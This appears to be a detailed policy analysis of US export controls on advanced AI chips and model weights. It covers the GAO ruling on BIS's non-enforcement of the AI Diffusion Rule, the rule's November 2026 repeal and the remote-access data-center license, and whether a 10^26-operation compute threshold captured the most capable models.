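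GAO replied that the test determines when a private party can sue an agency, whereas the Congressional Review Act is about Congress's power to review what agencies do. It also found that the instruction was not provisional, because Commerce had told its officials to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, with no comment period or later decision that might change the instruction. GAO had earlier decided that draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology was not a rule, but in that case the agency had asked for comments and planned to revise the draft.

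Commerce also argued that it was only explaining how it would use its enforcement discretion. Agencies can't pursue every violation, and GAO had accepted that some enforcement policies are matters of procedure. Commerce cited two GAO decisions, one on a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who crossed the border illegally, and the other on the end of a program that sent migrants back to Mexico while they waited for hearings.

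GAO answered that in both of those cases, immigration law still determined migrants' rights and obligations, and only the government's handling of migrants' cases had changed. Commerce, by contrast, had set aside the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements, including the license requirement for weights, for everyone. GAO thought this was closer to a January 2026 case in which the credit union regulator used a press statement to end a requirement to report income from overdraft fees. GAO had decided that the statement was a rule because it changed what credit unions had to do.

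Commerce had also weakened its own case by telling GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". GAO quoted this as evidence that the policy affected companies as well as government staff.

GAO's reasoning is convincing about the policy's practical effect but less so about companies' legal obligations. GAO itself said the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. If so, Commerce could argue that exporters had the same duties as before and were just unlikely to be penalized for ignoring them.

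A 2024 GAO decision about student loans seems to support Commerce on this point. The Education Department had suspended most consequences of missed payments for 12 months, and GAO found that this did not change borrowers' obligations, because the payments were still due. GAO distinguished the two cases because the department planned to resume penalties, while Commerce was acting as though its rule no longer existed. The difference is real, but it depends on what Commerce intended to do next rather than on any change in the regulations.

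### What the decision changed

GAO concluded that Commerce should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress before it took effect. But GAO could not order BIS to enforce the weights control or stop using the policy. The law firm Pillsbury wrote after the decision that BIS had not submitted the press release or indicated whether it would.

On 18 May 2026, Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026). In Senate practice, printing such a decision can start the period for a resolution of disapproval when an agency has not submitted the rule.

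Congress could have passed a resolution to cancel the non-enforcement policy and prevent BIS from issuing substantially the same policy again. But the resolution would have needed President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. BIS kept the policy in place until it repealed the rule.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the decision mattered to companies. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, including those involving covered model weights. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* described the problem as a procedural irregularity that made no difference to companies following the older rules.

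### The risk of following the press release

If an American developer had given a covered model to a Brazilian company in September 2025, the published regulations would have required a license, but according to the press release, BIS would not have penalized the developer for lacking one.

The government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, so the developer could face one until September 2030. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, which would leave a new administration more than a year and a half to act.

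The Brazilian company might also violate General Prohibition 10, a provision of the EAR that forbids using, storing, selling or servicing an item while knowing that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. A hosting company that stored the model could face the same risk.

A penalty seems unlikely. As Pillsbury noted, companies could argue that they had relied on BIS's press release. BIS would find it difficult to justify punishing them for that. Still, a cautious developer could avoid the risk by selling access through an API instead of exporting the weights.

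### How the policy confused the chip rules

The non-enforcement policy caused a bigger problem for chips, because the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten an older restriction that the administration wanted to keep.

Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to the foreign offices of companies based in China, Macau and other Group D:5 countries. The AI Diffusion Rule made this part of a new worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips, but left the existing requirement in place for a less powerful class.

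When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could not tell whether the older restriction still applied. On a literal reading, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia might have needed a license for the less powerful chips but not for the most powerful ones, a result BIS almost certainly did not intend.

In late May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington, alleging that the United States had effectively stopped restricting Chinese companies' access to the best chips, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). On Sunday, 31 May, BIS published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS explained there that the older restriction still applied because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule, and that the non-enforcement policy covered only sales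 to other companies.

This made the policy clearer, but according to BIS, the surviving restriction was now in the section that the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten. The bureau was therefore enforcing part of the text of a rule it had promised not to enforce.

The change of section also meant that an exporter could be liable without knowing that the chips were for a company based in one of the listed countries. The 2023 restriction applied only when the exporter knew this, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. Baker McKenzie, however, described the non-enforcement policy as effectively a return to the 2023 version.

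NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that it was unclear how many chips had reached Chinese subsidiaries in the meantime. BIS told bona fide data-center operators they could keep using their chips "until further notice", so it did not try to undo past sales right away. In July, Warren demanded documents from Kessler about the loopholes, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

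When BIS stopped enforcing ECCN 4E091, it had no earlier weights control to return to, and no other entry on the Control List was written for the weights of advanced models.

The rescission also removed red flag 28, an indirect restriction on computing power that had discouraged American cloud providers from helping Chinese customers train advanced models. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that this appeared to reopen a loophole for such training. BIS issued guidance about such training on the same day as the May 2025 press release, but it did not replace the weights control.

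### The repeal of November 2026

BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, as part of the remote access rule. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the regulation. The press release announcing the regulation mentions neither the AI Diffusion Rule nor model weights. In the regulation's summary, BIS says the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and presents the repeal as a formality following the May 2025 announcement.

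BIS again used an interim final rule, the procedure that trade associations had criticized in January 2025, and gave the public until 19 January 2027 to comment.

*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, lists the provisions that BIS removed. Morrison Foerster identifies two important provisions that BIS kept.

| Provision | What it did | Result |
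|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091, with its license requirement and definition of model weights | Controlled closed weights trained with 10^26 or more operations | Repealed |
| Foreign direct product rule for weights | Extended control to covered models trained abroad on advanced chips subject to the EAR | Repealed |
| Red flag 28 | Warned cloud providers about training covered models for some foreign companies | Repealed |
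| AIA exception and list of 18 partners | Let companies from favored countries receive chips and weights without a license | Repealed |
| Low Processing Performance exception | Let buyers receive small numbers of chips without a license | Repealed |
| Data-center validated end-user program | Approved large operators in advance and limited their chips | Repealed |
| Worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips | Required a license by default for every destination | Repealed |
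| Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception | Let chipmakers develop, produce and store advanced chips abroad without a license for each shipment | Kept |
| Worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips | Brought foreign-made chips under the EAR whatever their destination | Kept |

Repealing ECCN 4E091 also ended the special storage conditions for weights. A French developer that trains a model on Nvidia chips no longer needs a US license under that entry to give a copy to a Swiss bank. An American developer can send closed weights to a company in India without one, however many operations it used in training.

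American closed weights remain subject to the EAR after the repeal. Weights that match no other entry on the Control List are EAR99 items, so the general restrictions on embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients and forbidden uses still apply.

The manufacturing exception remains useful because license requirements still apply to some of the countries where chipmakers process, package and test unfinished chips. The other surviving provision gives BIS more power by applying the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to the whole world. Before the AI Diffusion Rule extended it in January 2025, the foreign direct product rule covered only some destinations and buyers. BIS kept the extension when it removed the worldwide license requirement.

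A chip made in Taiwan with American technology is therefore subject to the EAR even if its maker ships it directly to Brazil. BIS can require a license for such a shipment, and in the same regulation it required one for advanced chips going to Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia.

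## What replaced the rule

When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it promised a simpler replacement. Until the administration issued that regulation in November 2026, it relied on guidance, individual licenses and agreements with foreign governments. The new regulation covers chips and rented computing power. None of these measures created a new control on model weights.

### The guidance of May 2025

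BIS published three guidance documents on the same day as its press release. They explained how officials read the existing rules and did not add any license requirements.

One was a policy statement on chips used to train AI models for companies based in China, Macau and other countries under arms embargoes. BIS warned that a supplier could need a license if it knew that a data center would train a model for such a company and that the model would serve military intelligence or help develop weapons of mass destruction. A data-center operator that already owned the chips could also need a license before using them this way, because the EAR treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. Americans who supported the training, for example by servicing the servers, could need one too.

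The warning covered only a small part of the business. If a Chinese retailer rented 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a customer-service chatbot, nobody needed a license. "Knowledge" under the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't ignore the evidence. But a customer training a model for an intelligence agency is unlikely to tell its cloud provider. Red flag 28 in the AI Diffusion Rule had concerned an easier question, whether the customer planned to send the finished weights abroad.

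In another document, BIS reasoned that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had probably been designed with American software or made with American equipment, and that Huawei had probably obtained them without the required license. A company that knowingly bought or used such chips could therefore be breaking US law under General Prohibition 10, even outside the United States. BIS made an allowance for people who obtained a chip only to test what it could do. It first stated in its press release that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated export controls, but later softened this to a warning about the risks.

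The Huawei guidance addressed industry's main argument against the chip limits, that foreign customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Customers who feared American penalties would have less reason to switch. A week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project using 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, and the minister's office withdrew the remarks the next day. The office gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the guidance was the cause.

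The last document listed signs that a buyer might be planning to pass chips on to China. They included a delivery address in a residential building and a data center whose operator could not show that it had the power and cooling to run the servers. Exporters were supposed to investigate such signs before shipping.

### Deals with the Gulf states

Since 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so the administration could negotiate quantities and conditions without writing a new rule.

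During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Press reports described a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and most of the rest for American companies. The UAE promised to finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones.

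These were much larger numbers than the AI Diffusion Rule's ceiling for an approved Emirati company, which was equivalent to 320,000 H100s. If the 500,000 chips were Nvidia GB200s, a single year's imports would have provided about four times as much computing power. (American companies could have added more chips under their own ceilings in the old rule, so the real difference was smaller.)

Actual approvals came more slowly. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42's share under the reported agreement would have been 100,000 chips a year.

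Officials can tailor a negotiated license to one buyer and ask for things a general regulation could not easily require, such as investment in the United States. But other governments then have little idea what they would have to offer. Poland complained in 2025 that nobody could explain how BIS had chosen its 18 partners, and private negotiations do not resolve that complaint.

The deals also affected where model weights could go. OpenAI was one of the companies behind the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have had to meet the storage conditions before copying a covered model there. Without that rule, any American requirement to protect the weights would have to come from the chip license conditions or a separate agreement.

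### Promoting American AI abroad

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a program to promote exports of American AI. Under the order, the Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose complete packages, including chips, data storage, AI models, security measures and applications for uses such as education or farming. Each group would name the countries it wanted to sell to and the federal help it needed. The government could support the proposals it selected with loans, loan guarantees and diplomacy.

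A package could offer API access to a model or a copy of its weights, as long as it complied with export controls. By then, BIS had stopped enforcing the control on weights.

### The January 2026 policy and the withdrawn draft

The administration also became more willing to allow chip sales to China itself, but the Bureau of Industry and Security attached conditions to its January 2026 policy on Nvidia's H200. Under the terms in the Federal Register, total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers. Exporters also had to show that chip factories would not divert capacity from American orders, and the Chinese buyer had to screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

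With the last condition, BIS was already using chip licenses to control who could use a computer remotely. But the condition applied only to buyers who needed a license. Because BIS was not enforcing the worldwide license requirement, a data-center operator in Malaysia could buy better chips than the H200 without applying for a license, then rent them to a Chinese company.

In February 2026, the Commerce Department sent other parts of the government a draft regulation on chip exports for review. It withdrew the draft in March, so exporters never had to follow it. Malaysian operators could go on buying and renting out chips in this way until November.

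### Why renting out a computer was not an export

The gap came from an old interpretation of what an export is. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a January 2009 BIS advisory opinion placed the supply of computing power through cloud services outside the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014.

An export normally involves sending someone a physical item, software or technical knowledge. A company in Shanghai that rents a server in Singapore receives none of these, because it sends in data and gets results back while the chips stay in Singapore. Similarly, BIS did not count it as an export when a foreign user ran a program on an American server, provided the user could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

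This interpretation was less of a problem when what mattered about an advanced computer was where it was and who had it. But an AI developer can get nearly everything it needs for training remotely. After October 2023, a Chinese company's Singapore office needed a license to buy a single H100, but the company could rent thousands from a Singaporean operator and download the weights of the model it had trained.

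Under the remote access rule, BIS requires a license to supply or transfer the chips when they will be used to provide computing power to certain customers. The rule does not redefine renting as an export. Wiley says the rule "materially narrows the scope" of the older interpretation without entirely overturning it.

The approach does not cover chips that stay in the United States, because they are neither exported nor transferred within a foreign country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. It expects further legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS explicit power over remote access.

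### The license for data centers

Under the remote access rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to any foreign data center if it knows that the site will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country in Group D:5. It also needs one if the customer's ultimate parent company is based in one of those places. BIS reviews applications case by case.

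A significant amount means a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP, equal to about 760 H100s, or about 300 GB200s at the 16-bit speed that Anthropic gave in its 2025 comment. The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly limit on license-free imports was more than twice as high, but it applied to all of a buyer's chips. The new threshold covers only the computing power that an operator supplies to companies from the listed countries.

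For example, an operator in Osaka might buy 5,000 H100s and rent 1,000 of them to an AI developer in Beijing. Those 1,000 chips have about 15.8 million TPP, so a supplier that knows of the plan needs a license, even though chips for Japan normally don't require one. If the operator rents the developer only 500 chips, the total is about 7.9 million TPP and the supplier doesn't need a license.

BIS adds up the computing power at what it calls linked data centers, because operators could otherwise avoid the threshold by dividing their chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system, including through digital links. Suppose an operator provides 300 H100s to Chinese customers from each of three sites in Malaysia. Each site supplies about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but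 if the three are linked, the total is about 14.2 million.

Large cloud companies routinely connect their data centers, so it may be hard to say where one linked group ends. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the computers that serve customers from the listed countries separate from the rest. It expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important topics in the public comments.

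It is also unclear whether an operator should count its customers separately or together. In explaining the control, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. An operator renting 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies would be below the threshold if it counted them separately, but above it if it took the cautious approach and added them together.

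The license requirement covers most of the advanced chips in ECCN 3A090, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply to covered US-origin items, so American chips remain controlled even when they are built into a server in Taiwan.

### Later customers and existing data centers

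A supplier may have no reason to expect Chinese customers when it ships the chips. If the data center later provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from the listed countries, its owner or operator must get a license. This applies even if the operator bought the chips secondhand and had no role in the original export.

BIS also expects data centers, chip factories and exporters to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. This could be difficult when a customer is a small company in Singapore whose main investor is a fund registered in another country. The older chip controls raised the same problem, but it may be harder for a cloud provider, which may have thousands of customers and gain new ones every day.

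Operators that were already providing this much computing power when BIS published the rule on 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat could matter a lot to an operator that needs new chips every year, but it is an unusual way to state a legal duty.

BIS's difficulty is that these operators may have bought their chips lawfully and rented them out under an interpretation that BIS itself had published. A new customer or a new use can count as a transfer, but a transfer is harder to identify when an operator continues on 20 November what it was doing on 18 November. Morrison Foerster says that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of these arrangements. An operator that loses access to new chips may well challenge those assertions in court.

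### The exclusion for recommender systems

The data-center license is not required for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show each user. BIS reasoned that these systems, as used by online stores and social media companies, do not pose the same national security threat.

The exclusion spares some large Chinese businesses that operate abroad. A shopping company could rent 2,000 H100s in Thailand to recommend products to Thai customers, and the operator would not need a license under this part of the rule. (The supplier would still need one to ship the chips to Thailand, for a separate reason.)

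The chips are the same ones developers use to train language models. If the shopping company used them for recommendations during the day and to train a chatbot at night, the exclusion would not cover the chatbot training. The operator would therefore have to know what its customer was doing, though cloud providers often promise not to look too closely at their customers' work. The operator might get some clue from the pattern of use, since a large training run keeps many chips busy together for weeks. But recommender systems also need training, so the pattern alone might not show which kind of model the customer was training.

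### The five countries

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS said these countries had a higher than normal risk of buyers passing chips on to places barred from receiving them. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security advisor.

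BIS will consider each country's export controls and its cooperation with the bureau when reviewing applications, according to *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about how the new US chip rules affect investment in Southeast Asian data centers.

Companies based in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, do not need this license. They must file monthly reports to qualify for the exemption (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Microsoft could therefore receive chips for its own data center in Malaysia without this license, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one. However, Microsoft would still need a license to rent 1,000 H100s at that site to a Chinese AI developer.

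Along with the five additions, BIS restored the older license requirements for several dozen countries, including China and the Gulf states. Most other countries now face fewer restrictions than they would have under the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies in Poland, Switzerland and India, for example, can now import chips without a license unless they serve too many customers from the listed countries.

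Singapore and Brazil have done much worse. They no longer face a numerical limit, but they have also lost the exception for small orders, so a university in São Paulo may now need permission to buy a few servers.

The five governments have another incentive to cooperate besides getting licenses approved. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and might respond by restricting imports, adding license requirements or lowering a country's status in the export control system. It could also blacklist the companies involved. According to Huxiu, a company that violates the rule faces a civil fine of up to $374,474 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is higher, and a criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years in prison.

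BIS also made it harder for chip designers in countries subject to the license requirement to have advanced chips made elsewhere. Since January 2025, factories and packaging companies have had to presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centers unless they can show otherwise. The new rule leaves them fewer ways to do so when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in one of those countries. Without this restriction, a company that could not buy Nvidia's chips might order similar ones of its own design from a factory in Taiwan.

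### Early reactions

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called the new restrictions an important step toward protecting America's lead in AI (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The committee had already supported worldwide controls in January 2025.

China objected the day after BIS announced the rule. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (an attempt to apply American law in other countries), according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the American and Chinese presidents had agreed. It threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*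 (2026).

The Southeast Asian governments were more accommodating. Singapore sought trusted access to American technology, and Indonesia promised to carry out the requirements. Malaysia considered a law that would make data centers disclose who operates them and what chips they import. According to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026), it emerged on 24 November that Malaysian data centers were being told to avoid seven companies on the American blacklist, including Singapore's Megaspeed. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips.

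Suppliers reacted quickly as well. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) relays a report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers with Nvidia's chips, reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. The rule allowed about a month for shipments already on their way to arrive, but this did not cover orders still in a warehouse.

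Banks also suspended $500 million in credit for a data-center project linked to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026). A lender has good reason to worry if a project's main tenant may have to leave by February. Nanos and colleagues write that some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled AI cloud business by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the firm's findings, *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

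These reports cover less than three weeks, and some of the business may return once companies have licenses or understand the rule better. But the reports suggest that the control affected large, established suppliers immediately. It may have less effect on smugglers, who were already breaking the law.

Smuggling could be a very large part of the problem. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Nanos and colleagues offer public evidence from trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China.

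Most of that gap need not involve smuggling. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first sent, so a server shipped legally through Malaysia appears in only one set of figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no license. The prices are better evidence of smuggling. Shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too much for an ordinary server and about right for one full of AI chips. The license for the five countries is aimed at this route, since it lets officials examine a buyer before the chips leave.

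SemiAnalysis expects that, if the rule works, Chinese developers may adapt by training models inside China and using foreign data centers to run them for customers. But running a model for foreign users can also require more than 760 H100s, and BIS says it wants to restrict computing power for "training or running" advanced models.

### What still applies to closed weights

BIS repealed ECCN 4E091 without creating another entry for model weights. Closed weights are now generally EAR99 items, so only the general rules on destinations, recipients and uses apply to them.

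An exporter has to check first the destination and then the recipient. Sending almost anything to Cuba, Iran or North Korea requires permission, even EAR99 items. BIS also keeps a blacklist called the Entity List, and most companies on it cannot be sent any item subject to the EAR without a license. BIS added the Chinese AI developer SenseTime in 2019 and another, Zhipu, in January 2025, so an American company could not send either of them a closed model without a license.

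A license is also required if the exporter knows that the weights will help someone make chemical or biological weapons or, in most cases, nuclear weapons or missiles. The same applies if the exporter knows they are for a military-intelligence organization in China, Russia or certain other countries. The separate rule on ordinary military users is narrower for China. It has long covered only specified items there, and EAR99 items are not among them. A Chinese army unit that was neither on the Entity List nor involved in intelligence or weapons of mass destruction might therefore fall outside all of these rules.

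These restrictions depend on who the recipient is and what the exporter knows. They would stop an American developer from knowingly giving a model to a weapons laboratory, but they do much less to prevent a legitimate recipient, such as a bank that keeps the weights on an ordinary server, from losing a copy.

The same general rules apply to a company in Shanghai. The developer can send it closed weights without a license if the company is not on the Entity List and the developer has no reason to suspect a forbidden use. But a Malaysian operator would need a license to rent the same company 1,000 H100s. The United States therefore controls a Chinese developer's access to computers for training its own model more tightly than its access to a finished American model.

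The leading American developers have little reason to give such a copy to a Chinese competitor, so few transfers are likely. A struggling company, or one with less valuable models, might be more willing.

BIS can also act against a particular company without writing a general rule, by sending it an "is informed" letter that requires a license for a specified item, destination or user. BIS used such letters to stop Nvidia from selling A100 and H100 chips to China in 2022, weeks before it published the first chip controls. A letter about a model's weights would work the same way and would not need a compute threshold.

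The June 2026 directive on two Anthropic models was a similar measure. Acting case by case lets officials respond to what a model can do, even if it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But they have to learn about the model before the developer sends the weights abroad, and other developers cannot tell in advance which models will need permission.

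## Whether 10^26 operations picked out the right models

Developers can tell in advance from a published threshold which models need a license, which they can't do from a letter about one company's model. But a threshold is useful only if it covers roughly the right models. BIS meant the threshold of 10^26 operations to cover only the next generation of models, which it expected to be dangerous.

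### The case for counting operations

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It argued that more compute generally produces a better model when the architecture stays the same, and that developers set a compute budget before training begins. A company therefore knows from the start whether the finished weights will need a license, even though it can't yet know how much the model will help someone make a pathogen.

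Meta's four original LLaMA models show the relationship between training compute and capability clearly, because Meta released them together in February 2023. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. Meta trained the four models with between 4.0 × 10^22 and 5.5 × 10^23 operations, and they score about 92, 97, 105 and 109, from least to most compute.

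The other attraction of a high threshold is that it exempts nearly all developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and only once or twice a year. It expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it still covers only a few companies. BIS also thought a lower threshold would achieve little, because copies of models below 10^26 were already on servers around the world and foreign developers had models of their own.

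*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) claims less for thresholds, calling them "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" and treating them as a way to select models for closer examination. BIS, by contrast, required a license for closed models above the threshold, usually with a presumption of denial, whether or not anyone had examined them.

### How many models crossed the threshold

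The rule covered no publicly known model when it took effect in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first to exceed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, released that February.

By 15 May, when companies would have had to start complying, one or two models had been trained above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reported two in April. The count is uncertain because of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI once estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, and later at 3.8 × 10^26. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 a week after the deadline. Epoch first guessed that it took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but later listed the figure as unknown.

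The count for late 2026 is even less certain. Epoch AI's capability tables give estimates above 10^26 for only three models: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. In 2026 Epoch still named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. Developers have almost certainly done larger runs since then, but they disclose too little for Epoch to estimate the training compute of most of their newer models.

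Other outside estimates bring the total to six or seven. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took 10 to 25 times as much compute as the original GPT-4, or roughly 2 to 5 × 10^26 operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts Anthropic's Mythos 5, and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about 1.3 × 10^27. The true number is probably higher, since nobody has published a good estimate for many of the other large models of 2026.

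In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold would therefore have covered very few models at first, but many more within a few years.

The cost of crossing the threshold has also shrunk relative to developers' budgets. At $2 an hour for an H100, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026.

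### The models it would have caught in 2025

Neither of the two models above the threshold in May 2025 was the most capable available.

| Model | Weights | Estimated training operations | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Closed | Unknown | 147 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | Closed | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137 |

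Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 scored no better than R1, and the margins of error on the three scores overlap, so they are best treated as equal. DeepSeek had trained R1 with about a ninetieth of the compute and published it a week after the rule took effect. An adversary would have had little reason to steal either closed model when R1 was free.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than both with a third of the threshold compute. When Anthropic supported the rule, it described its tests of this same model for biological weapons risk. The best public evidence of danger therefore came from a model that the control would probably not have covered.

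The index is an average, and GPT-4.5 may have been better at things the index does not measure well. Even so, BIS wanted to restrict models that were clearly ahead of anything a foreign buyer could download, and the threshold covered two models that, by this measure, were not.

### Getting the same capability with less compute

Another case besides DeepSeek is gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, five months after GPT-4.5. It scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5, though Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 78 times less compute to train it. Part of the difference is that gpt-oss-120b reasons through a problem before answering, which helps on many benchmarks.

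Researchers disagree about how quickly such savings accumulate. RAND's figure of a halving every eight months until 2023 works out to nearly a threefold saving each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the smallest amount of compute that had reached each level of capability in models from 2023 to 2025, and found that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50, and warns that the evidence is poor.

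The rule stayed in the regulations for 22 months. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by half each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would have taken about 2.8 × 10^25 by the repeal. At Epoch's best guess for the rate of decline, it would have taken 1.5 × 10^24. Even at the slower rate, a developer could have stayed well below the fixed threshold and still trained a model with the capabilities that worried BIS.

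Small developers may gain less than these rates suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations separately and surveyed others. At small scales, these innovations could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. If so, a developer still needs a lot of compute to benefit fully, which supports using compute as a filter. But the threshold need not be as high as 10^26 operations, since DeepSeek trained a competitive model with 4 × 10^24.

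Training a model on another model's answers (distillation) can save more compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities and took 3 percent as much compute to train. Distillation may help explain how Chinese developers keep up with much less hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

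BIS had anticipated distillation and required developers, in some cases, to count a closed teacher model's training operations toward the student's total. This could work when one company trained both models. A company that collects answers from a rival's API doesn't know how many operations the rival used, and is unlikely to disclose that it collected the answers. The provision would have been hardest to apply to the foreign competitors that most concerned BIS.

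### Reasoning and the time spent on an answer

Reinforcement learning also weakened the link between compute and capability. BIS counted the operations used in this training, but in 2025 developers found that a fairly small amount of it could improve a model more than a much larger first training run.

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest example. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, following the trend of earlier GPT models would have meant about 10^27 operations of pre-training. This would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it also needed them for customers and experiments. OpenAI put more effort into reasoning instead. Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 operations, yet the model scored 13 points above GPT-4.5. Under the rule, OpenAI could probably have exported GPT-5, its best model in August 2025, without a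 license, but would have needed one for the weaker GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI finds that the best scores have risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

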